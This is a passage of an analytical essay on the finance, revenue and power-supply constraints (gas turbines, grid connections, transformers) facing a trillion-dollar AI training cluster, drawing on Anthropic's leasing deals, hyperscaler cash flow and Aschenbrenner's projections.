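Anthropic's figures for 2026, which Kahn reports, are doubtful. They total $12.1 billion, but earlier press reports put its compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. The discrepancy may arise because the $9.7 billion for research already includes inference, in which case research took about 75% of the total rather than 80%. The inference figure may also be incomplete, because it covers only the cost of serving customers and leaves out heavy use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff.

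Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a small part of research compute. Combining the shares they found with the table suggests that final runs use about 5% of OpenAI's total compute, 11% of Z.ai's and 18% of MiniMax's. The OpenAI estimate assumes that final runs took the same share of research compute in 2025 as in 2024.

On that assumption, OpenAI spent about $800 million on all its final runs in 2025, too little for a single billion-dollar run. If it spent $50 billion in 2026 in the same proportions, about $2.5 billion would go to final runs. This supports the view that at least one lab could have paid for a billion-dollar run in 2026.

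A training run can account for a small share of a lab's spending and still need a large cluster. For example, a run that occupies a fifth of a lab's chips for three months uses only 5% of the lab's chip time for the year. Company accounts report spending over a quarter or a year, so they can't show how many chips worked together at any one time.

### How large a cluster the contracts could pay for

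Anthropic's contracts may be large enough to pay for a trillion-dollar cluster, and rental prices indicate roughly how much hardware they cover. If OpenAI's capacity grew evenly during 2025, it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, so its $16 billion bill came to about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. Anthropic's Norwegian contract is for $10 billion for 133 megawatts over six years, which is almost the same rate, $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year.

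Anthropic has committed to pay $451.6 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion per year. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, that is enough to rent an average of between 8 and 9 gigawatts. The capacity will probably grow, since only $70.7 billion is due in the first year. If payments rise steadily, they would reach about $150 billion per year in late 2030, enough for 12 gigawatts. Data centers with that much capacity would cost at most about $460 billion to build.

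Even if suppliers deliver everything, the contracts signed so far would give Anthropic a compute stock worth less than $500 billion in 2030. The $900.9 billion total is larger because it counts rent for the same capacity year after year. The estimate of the stock's value is rough because rental prices may change and some of the payments are for buildings without chips. Anthropic could still sign many more contracts for 2030.

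Anthropic would need more compute than it has contracted for to keep up its present growth. If its compute spending kept quadrupling each year, it would spend about $100 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and its contracts cover roughly 70% of that. By the third quarter of 2028, its spending would reach a rate of more than $600 billion per year, several times what it has agreed to pay in any year.

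A single training cluster would be smaller than the whole stock, because the contracts cover many sites in several countries and different kinds of chips. Google's TPUs are probably the largest group. If all of Anthropic's spending on Google's cloud and on Broadcom's TPUs went to these chips over five years, Anthropic would be renting about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, which would cost about $170 billion to build. To use all of that capacity for one training run, Anthropic would have to link every site and stop serving customers on those chips until the run ended.

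## Who lends the money, and what revenue must repay it

Hyperscalers used to use cash from their businesses to pay for the data centers they rent to labs. As their spending outgrew that cash, they have turned to debt, share sales and leases (FactSet, 2026). Labs have also begun to lease chips from companies that exist only to borrow money and buy the chips, and the best-documented case is Anthropic's.

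### How Anthropic leased a gigawatt of chips

In November 2025 Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was then less than $9 billion. In August 2026 Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding for the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers to house them.

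A company called AI XPV Platform, not Anthropic, borrows the money for the chips. It is a *special purpose vehicle*, a company created for one transaction, and it owns only the chips and the related contracts. It buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually pay off the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

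Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, together with the investment firm Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The amount they have at risk therefore grows roughly in step with the equipment they could seize.

Broadcom, which earns money when Google's TPUs are deployed, gives most of the lenders further protection through a *backstop*, a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' loss if the borrower or tenant stops paying. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay these lenders, Broadcom pays them the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. Epoch AI calls this *vendor-supported financing*. The supplier supports the loan with its good credit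 rather than cash, and sells more equipment in return.

The debt has three parts, or *tranches*, with different claims on the money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Paid back | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

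Lenders in the B tranche depend on Anthropic's payments and on whatever the racks would sell for. They charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders, which would add $660 million a year in interest on $24 billion before any of the loan is paid off. A2 lenders also get their money back first, so the gap is an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth.

### Loans for the five data centers

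The data centers have a longer chain of contracts. A developer finds a site with power and permits, then sets up a project company that borrows the money for construction and owns the finished building. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the building, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
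|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 megawatts | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 megawatts | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 megawatts | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 megawatts | $3.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 megawatts | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |

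At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease with options to extend it for ten more. Google's backstop there takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf's commitment to finish construction. They charge 7.75% interest, which Hutcheson thinks reflects the risk of delays and the limits on Google's support. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in exchange for the backstop.

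If the TPUs fill all five sites, the two sets of loans come to about $35 billion per gigawatt. That is more than 90% of the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a data center including its chips. Debt therefore seems to pay for nearly everything, leaving the owners with little of their own money in the projects to absorb losses before the lenders do.

### Is finance the limit?

Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' computing power. Lenders assembled much of this money in early 2026, before most of the rise in Anthropic's revenue, so he considers the financing a good test of their willingness to lend against future growth. Some lenders took the risk on Anthropic without Broadcom's help, and the same kind of loan worked at five sites with different developers. The labs' revenue has grown since, so they should be able to support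 larger loans.

The test is somewhat weaker than it sounds. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so lenders who signed late in that period could already see the growth. The B tranche is also only 13% of the chip debt, and the lenders wanted a promise from Broadcom for the other 87%.

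A trillion dollars is twenty times as much as these loans. At Epoch AI's prices, about $680 billion of it would pay for servers and networking. If suppliers had to back 87% of that, they would be promising to cover almost $600 billion, and lenders would have to judge whether they could pay. A collapse in demand for AI would trigger the promises and cut the suppliers' income at the same time. Google, for example, would have to cover Fluidstack's missing rent just as it lost Anthropic as a cloud customer.

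Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $35 billion deal as the first on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. That is close to the 26 gigawatts a trillion dollars would buy, though several labs would share the capacity. But the platform is still a plan, and the lenders are still paying out its first loan.

None of these loans has been through a downturn either. Suppose the chip debt covers the full price of the racks, carries an average interest rate of about 6%, and is repaid in equal yearly payments. After two years Anthropic would still owe 63% of it. At the rate of depreciation that Cottier and colleagues measured, the racks would then be worth 52% of their original price, almost $4 billion less than the debt. They would be worth less than the debt until some time in the fourth year. In a downturn several labs might give up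 chips at once, and the racks would sell for even less. So far the market has moved in the opposite direction, with chip rental prices rising in 2026.

### Hyperscalers now spend more than they take in

The companies behind most of the industry's data centers have less spare cash than they did in 2025. *Operating cash flow* is the cash a business brings in from customers after paying its running costs. *Free cash flow* is what remains after subtracting capital expenditure, and a company can save it, use it to pay off debt or pay it to shareholders.

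In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet. Their capital expenditure was growing about 70% per year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

That forecast was about right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of the year and had operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

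| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch AI's trends crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | –$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Alphabet | –$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
| Amazon | –$33.5 billion | Around mid-2026 |
| Oracle | –$23.7 billion (year to May 2026) | Already crossed |

The figures for Meta and Amazon come from a Chinese business report by 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report earnings, three with negative free cash flow"). The figure for Oracle comes from an analysis on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext, which put Oracle's capital expenditure at 174% of its operating cash flow.

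Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative well before the trend implied. Alphabet's fell below zero in the second quarter for the first time since the company listed its shares in 2004, according to Fortune (2026). A single quarter can be unrepresentative, however. Alphabet's third quarter, for example, included a $5.2 billion EU fine and the cost of stockpiling TPUs to sell.

These companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because they pay for a data center up front but subtract its cost from their profits over several years. As of June, all five were profitable. They also have reserves. Meta still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities in October, as Phillips (2026) notes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

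But the five companies have used up their easiest source of extra cash. In the first nine months of 2026 they cut share buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, so ending buybacks would free little more. If spending keeps growing faster than cash flow, most of the difference has to come from lenders, new shareholders or the companies' savings. Alphabet raised about $12 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter. Microsoft, which could still fund its spending itself, sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in US dollars since 2017.

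The rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook and forecast cash deficits of $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026). S&P expects the big data center owners as a group to have negative free cash flow in both years and to recover by 2029. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) links a sharp fall in technology shares in late October to fears about this spending.

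Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion per year through 2030. At that level, one trillion-dollar cluster would use most of a year's spending by all hyperscalers combined. But these forecasts have been much too low before. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

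Lack of money has not yet forced the companies to cut back. The combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell slightly in October, to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Microsoft made the only cut, of $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. That supports Hutcheson's view that something other than finance is the immediate limit.

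### The Bank of England's warning

In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together with chipmakers and data center operators, hyperscalers borrow more than the governments of some large economies, including the UK.

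At that ratio, companies with good credit ratings sell about $3.8 trillion of bonds per year. A company borrowing a trillion dollars over three years to build one cluster would need about 9% of that market each year, slightly more than all hyperscalers together used in 2026. Bond buyers could conceivably supply this, but they would have to put a very large share of their lending into one project. PIMCO, a large bond investor, thinks the biggest AI bond sales are already testing how much long-term debt of this kind investors want.

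The Bank of England is also worried about debts that are hard to see. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Part of the opacity comes from special purpose vehicles and backstops like those in Anthropic's deals, because a guarantor's promise may not count as debt in its accounts until it has to pay. The Bank puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. PIMCO counts $822 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but not yet recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

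The same companies act as suppliers, customers and guarantors, so trouble at one could spread quickly to the others. The Bank also thinks AI borrowing may be raising interest rates worldwide, making loans more expensive for other borrowers.

The Bank is warning about the damage that a fall in expected AI revenue would do. It does not forecast a shortage of lending, and it expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value and then partly recovered. The Bank found that this smaller shock had little effect on other markets. Finance can therefore be plentiful in late 2026 and still become scarce later, perhaps suddenly, if lenders lose confidence in AI revenue.

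### What it would cost to repay a trillion dollars

When a borrower pays off a loan in equal yearly amounts, each payment is:

*annual payment = amount borrowed × r ÷ (1 – (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)*

Here *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years. Lenders charged close to 8% at Lake Mariner and for the tranche without Broadcom's backstop. At 8%, repaying a trillion dollars over five years costs $250 billion per year, or $1.25 trillion in total, of which $250 billion is interest.

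The owner must also pay to run the site. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts operating costs at $0.9 billion per year for a one-gigawatt data center, or about $24 billion per year for the 26 gigawatts that a trillion dollars buys. This brings the total to about $274 billion per year.

Market rents provide a rough check. OpenAI's bills and Anthropic's Norwegian contract both imply about $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, or about $330 billion a year for 26 gigawatts. At that rent, the owner would earn a margin of about a fifth over the cost of debt and operation, which seems plausible.

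Five years may be right for chips, but it is far too short for buildings and power equipment, which account for about $320 billion of the trillion. Lenders could spread repayment of that $320 billion over 20 years, the length of the Lake Mariner lease with its extensions. The table shows the annual payment to lenders, before operating costs, under different assumptions.

| Repayment period | 6% interest | 8% interest | 10% interest |
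|---|---|---|---|
| Everything over 5 years | $237 billion | $250 billion | $264 billion |
| Chips over 6 years, buildings over 20 | $167 billion | $180 billion | $194 billion |
| Chips over 5 years, buildings over 20 | $190 billion | $204 billion | $218 billion |
| Chips over 3 years, buildings over 20 | $284 billion | $298 billion | $312 billion |

The payment depends much more on how long the chips last than on the interest rate. Two percentage points of interest change it by about $14 billion, while shortening the chips' useful life from five years to three adds more than $90 billion. Backstops mainly lower the interest rate, so they only slightly reduce the revenue a lab would need. Their main value is in persuading lenders to lend at all.

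No single company could easily make these payments. Microsoft's operating cash flow was $58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $232 billion at an annual rate, which is less than the $274 billion it would owe each year for one cluster. The five hyperscalers together could cover the payments with a little over a third of their combined operating cash flow.

A lab could also raise part of the money by selling shares, and it would never have to repay that part. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, which would cover about 13% of a trillion-dollar cluster if the company spent it on nothing else.

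### How much the labs earn

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion. OpenAI's revenue is less clear. Press reports in September put it at $70 billion a year, but Axios reported in October that it was $20 billion lower because the first figure counted sales through partners in full. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

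When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, OpenAI normally counts only its own share of the price as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full amount, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks. The $70 billion figure for OpenAI used Anthropic's method and the $50 billion figure uses OpenAI's own, so the revision doesn't mean OpenAI lost $20 billion of sales.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $118 billion per year, less than half of the $274 billion that a trillion-dollar cluster would cost annually. They also can't spend all their revenue on one cluster. The Decoder reports that OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030 and that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google. When the labs' combined annualized revenue was about $70 billion, they were spending over $30 billion per year more than they took in.

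Anthropic's accounts give a more realistic estimate of the revenue needed. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, which was 59% of its revenue. If a lab spent the same share on compute and its only compute were a trillion-dollar cluster, it would need about $460 billion in revenue per year. If the buildings were paid off over 20 years, it would need about $390 billion. Both figures are more than the revenue of the whole generative AI market, which You and Bye put at close to $200 billion per year.

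Anthropic's revenue would reach $460 billion in spring 2028 if it triples every year, in spring 2029 if it doubles every year, and in spring 2031 if it grows 50% per year. All three rates are below what the labs have recently achieved. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, according to calculations by You and Bye.

Growth has since slowed at both companies. OpenAI's revenue hardly changed in the autumn, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and probably picked up again in the fourth. You and Bye think AI coding tools may have caused a one-time jump, as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT's launch and then only threefold in 2024.

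Lenders might not wait for a lab's annual revenue to reach $460 billion. Anthropic's annual revenue was about $9 billion when it announced a plan for which its backers put up almost $50 billion, or roughly 5.5 times that revenue. By the same standard, a lab could borrow a trillion dollars once its annual revenue reached about $180 billion. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level in early 2028, leaving about two years for construction before 2030. But those backers were financing a company that could still grow fivefold within months, whereas a lab with $180 billion of revenue would have to more than double it just to meet the payments.

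### Aschenbrenner's revenue milestone

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to persuade companies to make these investments. He estimated when a big technology company would earn $100 billion per year from AI, starting from OpenAI's revenue, which had doubled in about six months to $2 billion in February 2024. If that revenue reached $10 billion in early 2025 and kept doubling about every six months, it would pass $100 billion in mid-2026. He called this a very naive extrapolation.

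No AI lab reached $100 billion by the time he expected one to. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and OpenAI had just over $40 billion in August, so the two together passed $100 billion at almost exactly that time.

A hyperscaler might have passed the mark, but hyperscalers' accounts don't separate AI from other sales. Google's cloud business had sales of $30.7 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $123 billion per year and twice as much as a year earlier. Much of the growth presumably came from AI, and some of it from Anthropic's payments, so adding Google's cloud sales to Anthropic's sales would count some of the same money twice.

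Aschenbrenner thought that $100 billion of AI revenue would convince big technology companies to invest "many hundreds of billions" each. They began before revenue reached that level, and Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026. The current level of spending is therefore weaker evidence of returns than it would be if the revenue had come first. He also expected the first corporate bond sale of several hundred billion dollars around this time, whereas Microsoft's October sale was $25 billion.

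### Railways, telecoms, the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Aschenbrenner also defends his numbers by comparing them with earlier building programs. He calculates that a trillion dollars a year of AI investment would be about 3% of US GDP. In early 2026, AI investment was about 1.4% of US GDP. Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for hyperscaler spending in 2026 equals about 2.6%, though it includes projects abroad and some spending that is unrelated to AI.

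| Program | Size, according to Aschenbrenner | Approximate share of GDP per year | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo program | About $100 billion per year today, at their peaks | 0.4% | The US government |
| Telecom networks, 1996–2001 | Nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars | 1% | Shareholders and lenders |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | 40% of one year's GDP in total | 4% | Mainly shareholders |

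By 2026, AI investment as a share of GDP had already passed that of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the telecom boom, but it was still below the average for British railways. A trillion-dollar cluster built over three years would add about 1.1% of US GDP per year, so a country could pay for one without investing a larger share of GDP than Britain did in railways in the 1840s.

These precedents support Aschenbrenner's figure for 2027 much better than his figure for 2030. He projects that annual world investment in AI will reach $8 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of current US GDP. To support sums that large, he cites the share of GDP that China has invested for two decades and government borrowing in the world wars. But China's investment covers every industry, and wartime governments could repay their debts through taxes. He himself suggests that the trillion-dollar cluster may require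 a national consortium.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo had no private investors expecting a return. They show how much a government can spend on a goal it considers urgent, but they are weak evidence of how much lenders will risk.

Private investors did badly in the other two cases. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850, as many new lines earned less than their promoters had promised. After the telecom boom, Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Their shareholders lost almost everything, and their lenders recovered only part of their money. In both booms, investors put up enormous sums before the revenue existed, despite the prospect of losses, and building stopped only when the money ran out.

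The railways and fiber-optic cables remained useful for decades, and later owners could buy them cheaply and wait for demand to grow. In a trillion-dollar cluster, only the $320 billion of buildings and power equipment would last that long. The $680 billion of servers and networking would lose about half its value in two years, so if demand came five years late, most of what the lenders had paid for would be obsolete.

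## How long power, chips and factories take to supply

A borrower who raised a trillion dollars tomorrow would still have to wait for the equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, that sum buys IT equipment that draws about 26 gigawatts, or about 35 gigawatts with cooling. Aschenbrenner expected a trillion-dollar cluster to need 100 gigawatts. American power plants produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the 35-gigawatt cluster would use about 7% of that output.

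### Gas turbines

Gas plants are among the fastest large power plants to build. Their main component is a turbine, in which burning gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. An energy consultant told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient turbines. The main ones are GE Vernova in the US, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan.

GE Vernova publishes the most useful figures. They combine firm orders with *slot reservations*, in which a customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule before ordering.

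| Date | GE Vernova's gas turbine orders and reservations |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 50 gigawatts |
| September 2025 | 62 gigawatts |
| December 2025 | 83 gigawatts |
| March 2026 | 100 gigawatts |
| June 2026 | 116 gigawatts |
| December 2026 (expected) | At least 130 gigawatts |

The May 2025 figure comes from Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025), and the next two come from GE Vernova. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports the March and June figures. The forecast comes from ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) ("GE Vernova's order book reaches $197 billion"), which also reports that the company had signed agreements for 52 gigawatts since January.

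In December 2025 GE Vernova (2025) told investors that by the third quarter of 2026 it would be making turbines at a rate of 20 gigawatts per year, about a third of the rate at which it was signing contracts. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reports that the company plans to reach 24 gigawatts per year by 2028, with the extra capacity split between factories in France and South Carolina.

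The company may since have raised that target. According to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*, chief executive Scott Strazik said in September 2026 that the company was speeding up its capacity additions by 50%. That could mean adding six gigawatts instead of the planned four, which would bring output to 26 gigawatts per year, or increasing total capacity by half, which would bring it to 30.

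At 20 to 30 gigawatts per year, an order book of 130 gigawatts would take four to six and a half years to complete. The delivery dates are consistent with this estimate. In December 2025 the order book stretched into 2029, and by July 2026 Strazik was taking reservations for 2031, so a new customer waits about five years.

Some places in the queue may open up, because about half of the contracts at the end of 2025 were only reservations. So far, though, customers seem to be keeping their places. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that they turned 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026.

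The other manufacturers are busy too. wallstreetONLINE's *164.000.000.000 Euro an Aufträgen* (2026) put Siemens Energy's orders at €164 billion in November, though that includes grid equipment and wind turbines. ServerNews reported that Mitsubishi is modernizing its turbine production to meet demand from AI data centers, and that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility had overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from the US. New suppliers like Doosan could shorten the wait.

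Powering the 26-gigawatt cluster would take GE Vernova's entire output for 21 months at the 2026 rate, and the 100-gigawatt cluster would take five years at that rate. If Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi each made as much as GE Vernova, and all three sold to nobody else, they would need 7 months for the smaller cluster and 20 months for the larger one.

Gas turbine makers have many customers besides data centers. Eric Gray, who runs GE Vernova's gas power business, told Axios in May 2025 that data centers were "one of the smaller slivers" of demand. In autumn 2026 they made up about 20 of the company's roughly 100 gas equipment customers. That count somewhat understates AI's share, since utilities also buy turbines to serve data centers, as Entergy is doing for Meta in Louisiana.

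AI companies could try to outbid other buyers for gas turbines. A gas plant costs about $1 billion per gigawatt, while a gigawatt of AI computing rents for about $12.5 billion per year. A lab that gets its power a year sooner could pay several times the usual price for a turbine and still be better off. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, which would hardly deter such a buyer. But a higher bid only moves a turbine from one customer to another, and utilities with firm contracts may not want to sell their places in the queue.

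### Could gas power a 100-gigawatt cluster?

Aschenbrenner thought supplying 100 gigawatts was "surprisingly doable" with American natural gas. In Situational Awareness he estimated it would take about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. He was thinking mainly of *combined-cycle* plants, which use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, and he expected them to take about two years to build.

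His own figures imply somewhat more wells. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, produced about 36 billion cubic feet of gas per day, which he calculated could supply 250 gigawatts from combined-cycle plants or just under 150 gigawatts from simpler generators. At those rates, 100 gigawatts would burn about 14.4 billion cubic feet per day in combined-cycle plants or 24 billion in generators. A new well produces about 0.01 billion cubic feet per day, so combined-cycle plants would need about 1,440 wells and generators about 2,400.

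The difference doesn't affect his conclusion. A rig drills about three wells per month, so 40 rigs could finish 1,440 wells in a year and 2,400 in 20 months. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs working when he wrote and about 80 in 2019, so the industry has operated that many rigs before.

He also underestimated the drilling needed to sustain the gas supply. A well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its life, and he concluded that two new wells per month would replace what the cluster used. But combined-cycle plants of this size would burn about 440 billion cubic feet per month, the lifetime output of 22 wells. Drilling that many wells each month would take about seven rigs rather than one, which is still not many.

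Getting the gas to the plants may be harder than drilling for it. Epoch AI notes that the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said pipeline construction could be an obstacle and thought renewable energy might be more practical for AI data centers.

The cost of the plants is not a serious problem either. Aschenbrenner assumed just under $1,000 per kilowatt. Epoch AI gives about $900, or $2,500 with equipment that captures 95% of the carbon dioxide. Turbine prices have risen since, but even at $2,500 per kilowatt, 100 gigawatts of plants would cost $250 billion, compared with nearly $3 trillion for the cluster itself at Epoch AI's prices.

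The calculation fails because it assumes that plants can be built in two years. Epoch AI gave a similar figure in 2024, of under two years. But developers can't finish a plant until its turbines arrive, and turbines ordered in late 2026 will arrive in about 2031. To equip 100 gigawatts of plants within two years, manufacturers would have to deliver 50 gigawatts of turbines per year to a single customer, two and a half times GE Vernova's total annual output.

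The US has expanded gas power quickly before, adding a net 250 gigawatts between 2000 and 2010, or 25 gigawatts per year. At that pace, building enough gas plants to power a 100-gigawatt cluster would take four years and leave no new plants for anyone else.

The queue for turbines was much shorter in 2024. Even in May 2025, GE Vernova's orders and reservations amounted to two and a half years of production at the 2026 rate. A developer could have bought a few gigawatts of turbines and received them fairly soon. Aschenbrenner was right about the fuel and the money, and he did say that building enough turbines would be "the harder part". But manufacturers could never have supplied 100 gigawatts in two years, and the queue has since doubled.

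### Transformers, grid connections and permits

A data center that buys power from the grid needs *transformers*, which change the voltage, and enough power lines to carry the supply. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that new transformers could take up to two years to arrive. Connecting a new power plant to the grid took five years on average, and building a long-distance transmission line took about ten.

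The transformer shortage looks the easiest of these to fix. Prolec GE, a transformer maker that GE Vernova was buying, had put about $300 million into expanding its factories in the US and Mexico, according to Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript and summary of an investor call. Prolec's investment would peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028, a lag of about two years. Management saw no obvious bottleneck at Prolec at the time.

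But demand has risen quickly. The newsletter Briefs reports that data centers accounted for 10% of Prolec's sales in 2024 and that the company expected 20% in 2025. It also reports that GE Vernova's backlog for electrical equipment is about $42 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2022. Some of that growth may come from the purchase of Prolec. GE Vernova has also agreed to buy Trench, which makes components for high-voltage networks. That deal is due to close in late 2027, but buying an existing manufacturer doesn't by itself add output.

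Grid connections are a harder limit, because a very large cluster would overwhelm the grid in any one place. Northern Virginia, the world's best-known concentration of data centers, has nearly 300 of them, with a combined peak power of about 5 gigawatts in 2024. Epoch AI thought the region might reach 10 gigawatts by 2030. A single 26-gigawatt cluster would need 2.6 times that. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, so the cluster would need nearly four plants of that size.

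Much of the existing plants' output is already under long-term contract, and other customers may object when a data center tries to buy the rest. Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data center in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to limit the purchase to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

New large power plants won't supply electricity before 2030 unless someone has already started them. The most recent US power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, and Aschenbrenner says a gigawatt-scale nuclear plant takes a decade. He blames permits and environmental reviews for stretching projects from a few years to ten, and thinks the government could remove most of these delays if it wanted to. Removing them could speed up power lines and pipelines, but it would not make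 turbines arrive sooner.

### Ways round the grid

Many developers now generate power on site instead, at least until the grid connection is ready. They often use gas engines or *aeroderivative* turbines, which are based on jet engines and smaller than the heavy-duty turbines in large power plants. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative and 52 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter of 2026.

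Small generators arrive sooner, and a data center can start up with the first few. But by Aschenbrenner's figures, simple generators burn about 1.7 times as much gas as a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity. A 26-gigawatt cluster would also need about 1,750 engines of 20 megawatts each, not counting spares.

On-site turbines also pollute the air around them, which brings legal trouble. ServerNews reported that SpaceXAI faced a possible $6.1 million fine over its construction in Mississippi and a new court case over its gas turbines there. A court order to switch the turbines off would be much more serious than the fine, which is tiny next to the $36 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026.

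*Fuel cells* generate electricity from gas without burning it. They are cleaner than engines and don't depend on turbine factories, but they still need a gas supply, and their makers produce far less capacity per year than turbine makers do.

Solar farms take less than two years to build and need no fuel. Aschenbrenner considered solar power with batteries workable but "rougher than natural gas", while NextEra's chief executive leaned toward solar. NextEra builds a great deal of renewable power, so he has an interest in the answer. The drawback is the number of panels needed, because they produce only about a quarter of their rated power on average. A steady 35 gigawatts would take roughly 140 gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries to cover nights and cloudy weather.

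Data centers could also use spare capacity on the existing grid. US power plants can generate about 1,200 gigawatts, well over twice what they produce on average, because utilities build enough for the few hours of highest demand. Not all of the difference is available, since wind and solar plants can't run on command. But a data center could connect without waiting for new plants if it agreed to use less power during peak hours, either by running on batteries or by slowing its chips.

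At a rent of $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, switching off for 1% of the year costs a data center $125 million per gigawatt, a hundredth of what it would lose by waiting a year for a full connection. Pausing a training run is less disruptive than pausing a service with customers waiting, because the developer can save the model's state and resume later.

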